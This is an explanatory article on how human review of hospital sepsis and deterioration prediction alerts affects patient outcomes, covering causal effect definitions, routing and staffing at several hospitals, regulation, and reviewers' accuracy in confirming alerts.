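# Human review of clinical AI alerts and its effect on patient outcomes

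## What a clinical alert is and what "the effect of review" can mean

A prediction alert is a message that hospital software sends when a patient's risk score crosses a set threshold. A statistical or machine-learning model calculates the score from the electronic health record to estimate how likely the patient is to develop a particular problem, commonly sepsis (a severe complication of infection) or sudden deterioration on the ward. In most hospitals, the alert goes first to a reviewer, usually a nurse, physician or pharmacist, who checks the chart and decides whether anyone needs to act. Hospitals adopt these systems hoping to reduce deaths. If deaths fall, the cause may be the model, the human review or the combination, and a study that can detect the drop often cannot show which.

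### From the record to the outcome

In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman is two days out from bowel surgery. At 2 a.m. a nurse enters a temperature of 38.4°C, a heart rate of 112 and a breathing rate of 24, and the laboratory posts blood results slightly worse than yesterday's. The model recalculates her risk score from the new values. The score rises from 0.04 to 0.11, which is above the hospital's threshold of 0.10, so the software sends an alert. The reviewer that night is a critical care nurse elsewhere in the building. She opens the alert, reads the surgical notes, looks at the trend in the vital signs and confirms the alert. Then she phones the ward doctor, who is the treating clinician. He examines the patient, agrees that an infection is likely and orders blood cultures and antibiotics, which start at 3:20 a.m. The outcome is whether the patient goes home a week later.

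Any of these steps can fail. The vital signs may reach the record two hours late, the score may reach only 0.09, the reviewer may be busy or dismiss the alert, and the doctor may disagree with her. Even if every step works, an alert can save a life only by changing what somebody does or when they do it. If the doctor had already ordered the antibiotics at 1.30, before the alert existed, the alert changed nothing.

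Hospitals organize the response to an alert in different ways. Popular Science's *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year* describes TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins that let clinicians confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), describes "code sepsis" protocols in which a positive screen brings a response team to the bedside. The team may be a dedicated sepsis team, the hospital's general rapid response team, or the nurse and doctor already looking after the patient.

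### Sepsis and the case for speed

Sepsis arises when the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) formally defines it as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Prescott and colleagues estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year worldwide. No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so doctors infer it from the history, the examination and the laboratory results. Whether an alert was "right" therefore depends partly on which definition a study uses.

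Singer and colleagues tie the definition to the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. An infected patient has sepsis if the total rises by 2 points or more because of the infection. Among hospital patients with suspected infection, a score of 2 or more is associated with a roughly 10% risk of death. Suppose the surgical patient's platelets have dropped to 130,000 per microlitre, which scores 1 point, and her creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has risen to 1.6 mg/dL, which scores another. If she started from zero, she now meets the criterion, though neither result looks alarming alone. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) revised the score's thresholds, so SOFA scores from older and newer studies may not be equivalent.

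Sepsis is treated with a sepsis bundle, a set of steps with time limits. New York State began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013. Staff had three hours to take a blood culture, measure lactate (a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate also needed a large volume of intravenous fluid within six hours. *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* describes a later version, in which staff should begin all of these steps within the first hour.

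The evidence for treating sepsis within a time limit is mostly observational. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis*, followed 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals. Each extra hour staff took to complete the three-hour bundle was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. The increase was also 4% for each hour of delay in antibiotics alone, but only 1% for fluids, a difference from zero that chance could explain.

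Prescott and colleagues now recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, when sepsis is probable or when the patient may be in septic shock, the most dangerous form, in which the circulation fails. If sepsis is merely possible and there is no shock, they allow up to three hours to investigate first. Their one-hour recommendation is strong, but they grade the certainty of its evidence "very low". Most of the studies were observational and adjusted poorly for how ill the patients were. Two randomised trials did not find that earlier antibiotics reduced deaths, but they were a weak test because most of their patients were not in shock and the difference in antibiotic timing between the two arms was well under three hours.

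Treating suspected sepsis quickly can also do harm. Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10 to 30% of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out to have something other than a bacterial infection, and unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and promote resistance. That is the argument for having a person review the alert before the patient gets antibiotics. A good reviewer therefore speeds up treatment for some patients and prevents it for others, and a count of deaths is a poor measure of how well the reviewer does the latter.

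### Sensitivity, false alarms and confounding

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom an alert flags. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that fall on patients who have the condition or will develop it. A tool can have good sensitivity but very poor positive predictive value. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2, a points score based mainly on vital signs, flagged 73.1% of sepsis cases and did not flag 81.6% of the patients without sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 6.5%, or about one real case in every 15 flags.

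The reason is that sepsis was rare in that population. The three percentages imply that about 172 patients in every 10,000 had it. The score would flag about 126 of them, along with about 1,808 of the 9,828 patients who did not have it. The same arithmetic applies to models used inside hospitals. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, report a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for one widely deployed sepsis model. Popular Science gives what is evidently the same result as an "88 percent false positive rate", but statisticians use that term for the share of unaffected patients whom a test flags. The 88% is the share of alerts that were false, which is the rate a reviewer encounters during a shift.

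Confounding is a difference between the groups being compared, other than the thing under study, that also affects the outcome. In Seymour and colleagues' data, the patients who had the bundle within three hours were older than those who waited longer (a median age of 73 against 71) and had higher lactate (2.8 against 2.5 mmol per litre). Both make death more likely, so the faster group started at a disadvantage. In the raw counts, 22.6% of the faster group and 23.6% of the slower group died, which means the odds of death were about 6% higher with delay. After the researchers adjusted for age, severity and other recorded differences, the odds were 14% higher. In another dataset, adjustment might close the gap instead of widening it, but it can't deal directly with a difference that nobody recorded.

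The same raw death rates, 23.6% and 22.6%, differ by one percentage point, or one death per 100 patients, but the relative difference is about 4%. Readers need the starting risk to interpret a relative figure, because a 15% relative reduction prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 patients if 200 would otherwise have died, but only 3 if 20 would have.

### Three effects and four cells

Prescott and colleagues recommend that hospitals run sepsis programmes combining screening, standard procedures and quality improvement. They add that future research should clarify which elements of quality improvement produce the benefit. For alerts, this means measuring the effect of the message separately from the effect of the person who checks it.

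Potential outcomes give a compact way to do that. Y(a, r) is what would happen to a patient, where a is 1 if the alert is on and 0 if it is off, and r is 1 if review is on and 0 if it is off. Review is on when somebody has the job of checking this patient's chart and deciding whether to act. When it is off, nobody has that job, but the treating clinicians still care for the patient as usual, and if the alert is on they may notice it themselves. The surgical patient therefore has four potential outcomes. Only one of them happens, so researchers must estimate the others from groups of patients. *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* (2022) uses the same notation for a study with a second factor whose assignment nobody knows. A hospital is in a similar position when it turns an alert on for some wards and leaves the checking to whoever has time.

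The unusual case is Y(0, 1), review without an alert, in which staff check the same patients' charts unprompted, as when a nurse makes rounds of the ward looking for trouble. The nurse has to check everyone, because a list of high-risk patients would itself be an alert. Researchers can later identify the comparable patients with a silent score, which the software calculates and stores without showing it to anyone. Checking every chart takes a lot of staff time. Suchi Saria, who led the work on TREWS and heads the company developing it, told Undark, in an article republished by Popular Science, that a clinician might need 20 to 40 minutes to scan one record for the signs the system looks for. At that rate, 1,000 charts would take about 330 to 670 hours.

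Three effects follow from the notation:

- The package effect compares Y(1, 1) with Y(0, 0): the alert, its review and the response together, against usual care.
- The alert effect compares alert on with alert off while the arrangements for review stay the same.
- The review effect compares review on with review off (or strong review with weak) while the alert stays the same.

"Stay the same" hides a choice, since review can stay on or stay off, and so can the alert. An invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose that these are the deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients under each arrangement:

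| Invented figures | Review off | Review on |
|---|---|---|
| Alert off | 200 | 190 |
| Alert on | 195 | 170 |

Together, the alert and review save 30 lives per 1,000 patients, but the number credited to each depends on which the hospital adds first. If a hospital with neither adds the alert first, deaths fall from 200 to 195, then to 170 when it adds review. Its managers will correctly credit the alert with 5 lives and review with 25. If a second hospital with identical patients adds review first, deaths fall from 200 to 190, then to 170 when it adds the alert. Its managers will, also correctly, credit review with 10 lives and the alert with 20.

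They differ because the alert and the review interact, meaning that each does more when the other is present. Separately they save 5 and 10 lives, a total of 15, but together they save 30. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, the explanation of a reporting guideline, notes that researchers can measure interaction by adding risk differences or by multiplying relative risks, and that the two scales can lead to different models. The choice hardly matters in this example, because both methods predict about 185 deaths with the alert and review in place, compared with 170 in the table.

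*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an extreme example, borrowed from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the protein has any effect alone. Similarly, an alert does nothing if nobody opens it, and the reviewer does nothing without the alert if staff would never look at those charts unprompted. In that case, the benefit can't be divided into a percentage for each.

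Averaging the two hospitals credits the alert with 12.5 lives and review with 17.5, which add up to the right total, but the alert's 12.5 describes a hospital that is half with reviewers and half without. That doesn't help a manager who already employs reviewers and wants to know what the alert would add. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Kahan et al., 2026) lists four effects of a treatment A that may be worth estimating when there is a second treatment B: A when nobody gets B, A when everybody gets B, A when people get B as they would in ordinary practice, and A plus B against neither. The averaged effect is not on the list. The third effect suits hospitals particularly well, because review in a real ward is seldom fully on or fully off. Some alerts get a careful look within minutes, others at the end of the shift, and a few get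 none.

Another approach counts the disputed lives separately. In Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, whose formulas appear in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, the alert can trigger review, and review can change how well the alert works. If every alert triggers a review and no review happens otherwise, the invented figures divide into 5 lives from the alert with no review, 10 from review as such, and 15 that are saved only because the alert triggers a review and the two reinforce each other. The fourth component is zero here. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that this joint portion, which analysts often regard as a nuisance, can carry clinical information. It does for a hospital, which would no longer save those 15 lives if it cut either the alert or the review. The division still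 depends on the baseline. If the baseline is "review on" instead of "review off", the alert's direct contribution becomes 20 again.

When the two interact, there is no single way to divide the effect between them, so researchers have to state which contrast their study estimates. Drug regulators already expect this of clinical trials. They call the target an estimand, which *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023), following the regulators' guidance, describes as a summary of what the outcomes would be in the same patients under the different conditions. Researchers studying alerts also have to describe the "off" condition, because usual care varies. Prescott and colleagues expect a code sepsis protocol to help less in hospitals that already find and treat sepsis quickly, so the 200 in the corner of the table would be different at another hospital.

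### Confirmed alerts and surviving patients

Researchers often have records from a single hospital where the alert is on and reviewers are at work. The obvious comparison is between patients whose alerts a reviewer confirmed promptly and patients whose alerts nobody confirmed. If the first group dies less often, the difference may not be the effect of review or of the alert.

Comparing patients whose alerts reviewers confirmed with patients whose alerts they did not confirm gives a fourth quantity, which may differ from all three effects. All of these patients belong to one cell of the table, Y(1, 1), so the comparison includes nobody from a ward without the alert or from a ward without review. It also compares different patients, not the same patients under two conditions. Reviewers decide which alerts to confirm partly by how the patient looks, which also predicts survival.

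In the invented hospital with both parts in place, 170 of 1,000 patients die. Suppose reviewers promptly confirm the alerts for 600 patients, of whom 90 die, while 80 of the other 400 die. The death rates are 15% and 20%, a difference of five percentage points, but the true effect of the package is three. A hospital where neither the alert nor the review has ever saved anybody could report the same rates if its reviewers tended to confirm the textbook cases, which were always likely to do well, and miss the confusing ones. If reviewers instead confirm the sickest patients first, the comparison can make a useful system look harmful.

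The comparison also counts dismissed alerts as "no response", even though they were reviewed. When a reviewer correctly dismisses an alert, the patient avoids antibiotics she did not need, but the comparison counts that benefit of review in the "no response" group.

Cyrus Shariat, an intensive care physician quoted by Popular Science, objected that the TREWS mortality result showed only that "this alert system that we're studying is more effective if someone responds to it". Even that claim is slightly too strong, because the patients who got a quick response might have done better than the others even without it. Hadweh and colleagues, however, count the same comparison as evidence that an alert can change outcomes, writing that in-hospital mortality fell by 3.3 percentage points when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours. That may well be true, but a difference in mortality between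 patients with confirmed and unconfirmed alerts is not enough to establish it.

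## How hospitals send alerts to the people who check them

The meaning of "no response" depends on how a hospital routes its alerts. At one hospital it means that no doctor filled in a page, and at another that a nurse closed a window without choosing an answer. At a third it should be rare, because a second nurse later checks the chart to see whether anyone acted. The routing also determines who reviews the alerts, and therefore what a hospital adds to a ward when it switches an alert on.

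### The treating clinician fills in a page

Johns Hopkins gave TREWS no dedicated reviewers. When a patient's score crosses the threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list, with no pop-up to interrupt other work. Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the page's three sections, which cover the nurse's assessment, the physician's evaluation and treatment management. Everybody can see all three, but only staff who can prescribe may place orders there. The page lists the measurements that went into the score and stars those that raised or lowered it most.

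The physician then confirms, dismisses or pauses the alert. Because the same physician is treating the patient, there is no handover, and they can order antibiotics from the page where they confirm the alert.

Across five hospitals and two years, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. That is higher than the usual response rate of 6 to 45% that Henry and colleagues give for hospitals without dedicated staff. Clinicians never entered an evaluation for the other 11%, and no second person is assigned to follow up on those alerts. An alert counts as unevaluated whether the doctor never saw it or saw it and treated the patient without filling in the page.

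### The bedside nurse decides whether to tell the physician

UC San Diego sends its sepsis alerts to nurses first. Its model, COMPOSER, is a neural network that estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. If the score is above the threshold, an advisory appears, but only when a nurse opens that patient's chart. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, explain that nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and may not open the right chart for some time.

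The advisory lists the main reasons for the model's alert and offers three answers: "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" and "will notify MD immediately". The first silences the advisory for 8 hours and the other two for 12. A nurse who picks the third can message the physician from the same window, and the physician decides on treatment. If the nurse thinks there is no infection, the physician may never hear of the alert, whereas nobody screens alerts this way in the TREWS arrangement.

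If the nurse leaves the chart without choosing a response, the software records "no acknowledgement". This happened with 5.9% of advisories, or about 14 a month. Boussina and colleagues list no silent period for these cases and don't mention anyone following up, so a second warning presumably depends on somebody opening the chart again. Nurses said they would notify the physician in roughly 55% of cases. The response pattern stayed steady over the five months of the study, which is too short to rule out later fatigue.

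The two emergency departments, which together see about 100,000 patients a year, had 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. The number was low partly because COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" instead of scoring it when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. The advisory also doesn't appear once staff have started the sepsis bundle.

Sending few alerts also limits how many patients with sepsis they can reach. Over five months the departments had about 1,175 alerts, and 1,152 of their patients met the study's definition of sepsis. In earlier tests, 20.1% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct. If that held in use, about 240 alerts were for patients with sepsis, so most patients with sepsis never had one. Staff had presumably already recognised sepsis in many of the patients without alerts.

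### Remote nurses read the chart and call the hospital

At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which runs 21 hospitals, the people who review alerts work away from the ward. Its Advance Alert Monitor scores patients outside intensive care every hour for the risk of any kind of deterioration, not just sepsis. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets the alert threshold at an 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours. At this threshold, the model flags 49% of the patients who deteriorate and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

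Ward staff in Kaiser Permanente's programme see neither the score nor the alert. Staff at the two pilot hospitals did see scores, on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kaiser removed the display when it expanded the programme and put a remote nurse between the alert and the rapid response team. It did this to spare ward staff from alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts that come too often. Kaiser's *Nursing Annual 2017 new knowledge innovations and improvements* (2018) describes the remote nurses as experienced critical care nurses with a master's degree or higher.

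After reading the chart, the remote nurse calls the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician, who can start a rescue protocol (which may include a transfer to intensive care), request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. Passing the alert through three people takes time, but it is designed to give 12 hours' warning and doesn't require an immediate response.

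Published accounts differ on whether the remote nurse can stop an alert. According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the nurse calls the hospital if the chart supports the score. Kaiser Permanente also says that remote nurses "determine if on-site intervention is needed". Paulson and colleagues, who helped to build the programme, describe something closer to a relay, in which the remote nurse makes a preliminary review, calls the hospital, and goes through the case with the rapid response nurse. A remote nurse who can stop alerts could mistakenly deprive a patient of a bedside visit, while one who relays them prepares the case and makes sure that someone deals with it.

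After an alert, the rapid response nurse has three hours to assess the patient, consult the physician and record this in the chart with a standard phrase. The remote nurse checks that this has happened. AHRQ reports that compliance is consistently above 90%, but this figure measures whether nurses wrote the note on time, not how much they changed the patient's care. Escobar and colleagues found lower mortality where the programme was running, but could not establish exactly what clinicians did after an alert or when.

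Only Kaiser's remote nurses see the alerts, so the effect of the alert is hard to separate from the effect of the review. If Kaiser removed the nurses and left the model running, nobody would see the alerts, and care would be the same as usual. The programme also added rapid response nurses, who were on duty around the clock with no regular patients of their own, and palliative care seven days a week. Hospitals that joined got all of this at once, so comparing them with hospitals that had not joined measures the combined effect.

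### A nurse telephones the emergency physician

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch also relies on a telephone call, but the nurse who makes it works in the same hospital and speaks to the physician directly. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes the setting, an emergency department with about 80,000 visits a year. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's chance of meeting Duke's definition of sepsis within four hours. Its results go to a web application that lists the department's patients.

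A rapid response nurse watches the list. When a patient is at high risk or already meets the definition, she checks the record and calls the emergency physician, who decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. If so, the nurse tracks the steps of the bundle and calls again if one is late. An alert can still go unanswered if she is busy with an emergency elsewhere, but once she has called, she knows whether anyone has dealt with it.

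The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that on an average day in Duke's six-month pilot, 14 patients met the sepsis definition and 7 were at high risk. If the two groups don't overlap, that is 21 possible calls a day, or nearly one for every ten patients who arrived. San Diego's two departments together had fewer than eight alerts a day. One nurse, or one per shift, handled Duke's whole list, while San Diego spread its alerts over about 140 nurses.

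### The software notifies the rapid response team

At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, the software automatically alerts the rapid response team when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index crosses a threshold. The index is a score from 0 to 100 that comes with the Epic record system. The team reviews each alert by checking the patient, without a remote nurse or ward nurse screening it first. This removes a possible delay and a possible wrong dismissal, but every false alarm takes up the time of staff whom other wards may need urgently.

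Hospitals can also reserve this route for the worst scores. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) describes two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia, where software turns each set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. A low score only requires nurses to measure the vital signs more often. At higher scores, the nurse must examine the patient and, depending on the score, tell the doctor. The highest scores require an immediate call to the medical emergency team, the Australian counterpart of a rapid response team. These steps are compulsory. Nurses can escalate further than the score requires, but unlike the nurses in San Diego, they can't dismiss an alert without seeing the patient.

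### Staffing a 350-bed hospital

At Kaiser's threshold of one new alert a day per 35 patients, a 350-bed hospital full of eligible patients would get 10 new alerts a day. Kaiser has not published how long each alert takes to handle. If the remote nurse spent 15 minutes reading the chart and telephoning, and the rapid response nurse spent 45 minutes examining the patient, talking to the physician and writing the note, the remote work would take 2.5 hours a day and the bedside work 7.5 hours. If reading a chart took 20 to 40 minutes, as Suchi Saria of TREWS suggested, the remote work would take 3.3 to 6.7 hours a day.

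The hospital can't hire a nurse for just 7.5 hours, though, because alerts come at any time of day or night. Keeping one nurse on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 nurses working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. AHRQ reports that Kaiser dedicated 4.2 full-time equivalents per hospital to rapid response nursing. In the 350-bed example, alerts would fill less than a third of the nurse's time. Kaiser's rapid response nurses spend some of the rest making rounds of high-risk patients, which is also a form of review and may help patients who never have an alert.

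The same calculation shows why Kaiser centralised the remote nurses. A single hospital with its own remote desk would need another 4.2 nurses to do 2.5 hours of work a day. Kaiser's 21 hospitals produce about 16,000 alerts a year, or 44 a day. At 15 minutes each, the first reviews take 11 hours a day. One nurse on duty could barely handle these if the alerts arrived evenly, and would also have to follow up earlier alerts. Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could copy this arrangement, because they lack the scale to spread the cost.

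Sixteen thousand alerts a year across the 19 hospitals that Escobar and colleagues studied is about two a day per hospital, well short of ten. The difference comes from the number of eligible patients. The hospitals had about 153,000 eligible hospitalizations a year, lasting around 3.5 days each, so an average hospital had some 77 eligible patients on any day. At one alert a day per 35 patients, that hospital would get about 2.2. A 350-bed hospital would get about seven if it had 250 eligible patients after leaving out empty beds and intensive care.

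The threshold matters far more than these adjustments. Blythe and colleagues report about 150,000 alerts a year at the larger Brisbane hospital, which has just over 1,000 beds, and 42,000 at the smaller one, which has 175. Scaled to 350 beds, the rates compare as follows:

| Alert rate | Alerts a day | Nurse hours a day, at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's 21 hospitals | 10 | 2.5 |
| Larger Brisbane hospital | about 140 | about 36 |
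| Smaller Brisbane hospital | 230 | about 58 |

The Brisbane counts include repeat alerts for the same patient, and many of the alerts require only another set of vital signs, so nobody would give each one a 15-minute chart review. At 230 alerts a day, those reviews would take seven or eight nurses working eight-hour shifts every day. Without that staffing, a hospital must choose between alerts that everybody has to answer and a careful review of each one.

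### Trust, workload and nurses' authority

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that had used TREWS for at least six months. Everyone preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, a pop-up based on fixed rules. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

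Few of the clinicians could say how TREWS differed from the old alert, and some wrongly believed that it too checked whether individual measurements had crossed set limits. They still used it, and came to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how the developers had tested it. They had little time to study the starred measurements in any one case. They said they still made the diagnosis themselves and used the alert as a "second pair of eyes" to decide whom to look at next. Some worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves.

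After early feedback from clinicians, who wanted to be able to check an alert at the bedside, the developers had this version of TREWS delay its alerts until the patient had a measurable sign of organ dysfunction. An earlier alert would leave more time for treatment, but the reviewer would have less evidence to confirm it and might dismiss it. A hospital that wants reviewers to agree with its alerts may therefore have to accept later ones.

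These interviews probably show TREWS at its best, because the participants were clinicians who had agreed to talk, all worked at one hospital where adoption was already high, and the researchers included the system's developers. Clinicians were less positive at a University of Pennsylvania hospital, where Ginestra and colleagues surveyed staff within six hours of each sepsis alert for *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning–Based Early Warning System* (2019). Of the nurses who replied, 42% found the alert helpful and 30% said it had changed the patient's care, compared with 16% and 9% of physicians and other prescribers. Only half of the nurses and under a third of the prescribers replied, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is wide. Prescribers may have already known what was in the alert. Nurses, who spend more time with the patient but can't order treatment, may benefit more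 from having a reason to call a prescriber.

Workload affects whether staff check an alert properly. In Brisbane, Blythe and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors, who often complained of alert fatigue and of scores that did not account for what was normal for the patient. For example, someone with chronic lung disease may always have low oxygen levels and so set off the same alert repeatedly. Participants also thought that the compulsory steps discouraged staff from thinking about why the patient was getting worse, and made them reluctant to act when their judgement differed from the score. Escobar and colleagues cite an American hospital where an automated version of a vital-signs score set off so many alerts that frontline nurses largely ignored it.

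At Duke, differences in rank made it difficult to pass on alerts. Under Sepsis Watch, a rapid response nurse telephoned an emergency physician about a patient whom the physician was already treating and the nurse might never have seen. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article in WIRED, reports that some doctors reacted with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the patient needed attention, the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro couldn't explain the algorithm's number as she could have explained a falling blood pressure: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

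In *Repairing Innovation*, a study of how Duke introduced the system, Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did next "repair". A new tool disrupts some of the habits and relationships a hospital depends on, and someone has to mend them before the tool works. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk based on that study, describes nurses using their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules. According to WIRED, they also developed new routines that made the alerts easier for doctors to accept, which is largely why Duke still used the system. None of that work appears in a description of the model or a count of alerts. Another hospital could install the same software, appoint a nurse to make the calls and get a different result.

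The Brisbane doctors gave more weight to hearing that a nurse was worried than to the score. Nurses there found the score useful when they had to persuade a doctor to come. An alert can therefore strengthen a nurse's case when she shares the concern, but weaken her standing when she is only passing it on. Interviews can suggest that alerts and their review interact in this way, but they can't measure how many patients are affected.

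### Rules on human review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the Food and Drug Administration reasons that a clinician facing a time-critical decision may not have time for this review. Software that issues alerts for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis therefore generally counts as a device, even if a nurse or physician checks every alert. The agency's January 2026 revision relaxed its policy on software that offers a single recommendation but kept time-critical alerts under device regulation. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them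 so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it automatically, and disregard or override its output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

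## How well reviewers tell true alerts from false ones

Letting reviewers override alerts helps patients only if reviewers can tell which alerts are false. One way to measure this is to treat the reviewer as a second diagnostic test that follows the model. This test has a sensitivity, which is the share of true alerts that the reviewer confirms, and a rate of false confirmations. It covers only patients the model has flagged, so it can remove patients from the flagged group but can't add patients the model missed.

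### TREWS as two tests in a row

The five Johns Hopkins hospitals, where the treating clinician is the reviewer, provide unusually full counts. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, counted 28,243 hospital stays and emergency visits in which a clinician evaluated an alert. They then applied a computerised definition of sepsis to the records and found 7,603 cases among them. Clinicians had confirmed 10,644 of the alerts, including 5,388 of those cases. Subtraction gives the rest:

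| Evaluated alerts | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Not confirmed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Total | 7,603 | 20,640 | 28,243 |

Of these alerts, 27% were for patients with sepsis. The share was 51% among the alerts clinicians confirmed and 13% among the rest. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the true alerts and 25% of the false ones, so a confirmation multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 2.8. Only 2.1% of all patients screened had sepsis, and the model's alert had already multiplied the odds by about 16. The model's task was easier, though, because most people who come to a hospital plainly don't have sepsis, and the clinicians saw only the patients who looked as if they might.

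Human review also missed true cases. Of 9,805 cases of sepsis in the five hospitals, the model missed 1,772. Nobody evaluated the alert in another 430, and clinicians did not confirm 2,215, which left 5,388 (55%) confirmed. Human review therefore missed more cases than the model did. Clinicians dismissed about seven false alarms for every case of sepsis they failed to confirm. They may have treated some of the unconfirmed cases anyway.

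These counts come from a preprint. Henry and colleagues report the same overall confirmation rate, 38% of evaluated alerts, in their peer-reviewed interview paper, but the split between patients with and without sepsis comes from the preprint.

Quick reviews were no less accurate than slow ones. Clinicians who answered within an hour confirmed 73% of the true alerts and 24% of the false ones. For reviews made more than six hours after the alert, the figures were 63% and 28%. The difference may arise because clinicians answer the clear cases first.

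### Dismissals that may have been right

Clinicians responding to a TREWS alert judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if signs of suspected infection and organ damage appeared within 48 hours of each other at any point in the stay. For example, a doctor might dismiss an alert on Monday after finding no infection in a man with heart failure, who then develops pneumonia and then sepsis on Thursday. The man would count among the 2,215, even though the doctor was right on Monday.

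The definition can also make reviewers look more accurate than they are, because it partly relies on clinicians' orders as evidence that somebody suspected an infection. A doctor who confirms an alert then orders cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and orders nothing, the case may never be counted. The reviewers' real sensitivity could therefore be above or below 71%.

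Henry and colleagues also looked at a narrower group, in which sepsis that developed after the dismissal is a less likely explanation. These 2,463 patients had no antibiotic order before the alert, received antibiotics within the next 24 hours and stayed on them for at least four days (or until death, hospice or transfer). All had an evaluation within three hours. Clinicians dismissed 712 of the alerts, again 29%. Some of these patients may still have worsened after the dismissal, because sepsis can progress a lot in a day, but all of them were treated for an infection soon after a clinician had said they did not have sepsis.

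Within this group, reviewers were 28% more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient had at most one of three typical signs (high lactate, an abnormal white cell count, an abnormal temperature), after adjustment for other differences. They were 46% more likely to dismiss it if the patient was sicker than average on a general severity score, perhaps because very ill patients have other explanations for bad results. They were 31% less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient over 70. The finding about missing signs matters most, because an alert can add the most when the patient doesn't look septic, which is also when a sensible doctor is inclined to dismiss it.

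The choice of reference standard can change a reviewer's apparent error rate even when the reviewer does nothing differently. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often people accepted a wrong AI reading of medical images. The rate was 15.6% under the original labels for 50 images and 7.8% under an independent radiologist standard limited to the 27 unambiguous images. Leaving out the ambiguous images accounts for part of the drop, but new labels on five images also reclassified 101 errors as correct agreements and 51 correct agreements as errors.

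### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can show how a doctor would have judged the same patient without the alert, which hospital records can't. They usually use vignettes, which are written case descriptions based on real patients. Most test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is overriding it when it is right. In the TREWS table, the 5,256 false confirmations may include cases of over-reliance, and the 2,215 unconfirmed cases may include cases of under-reliance.

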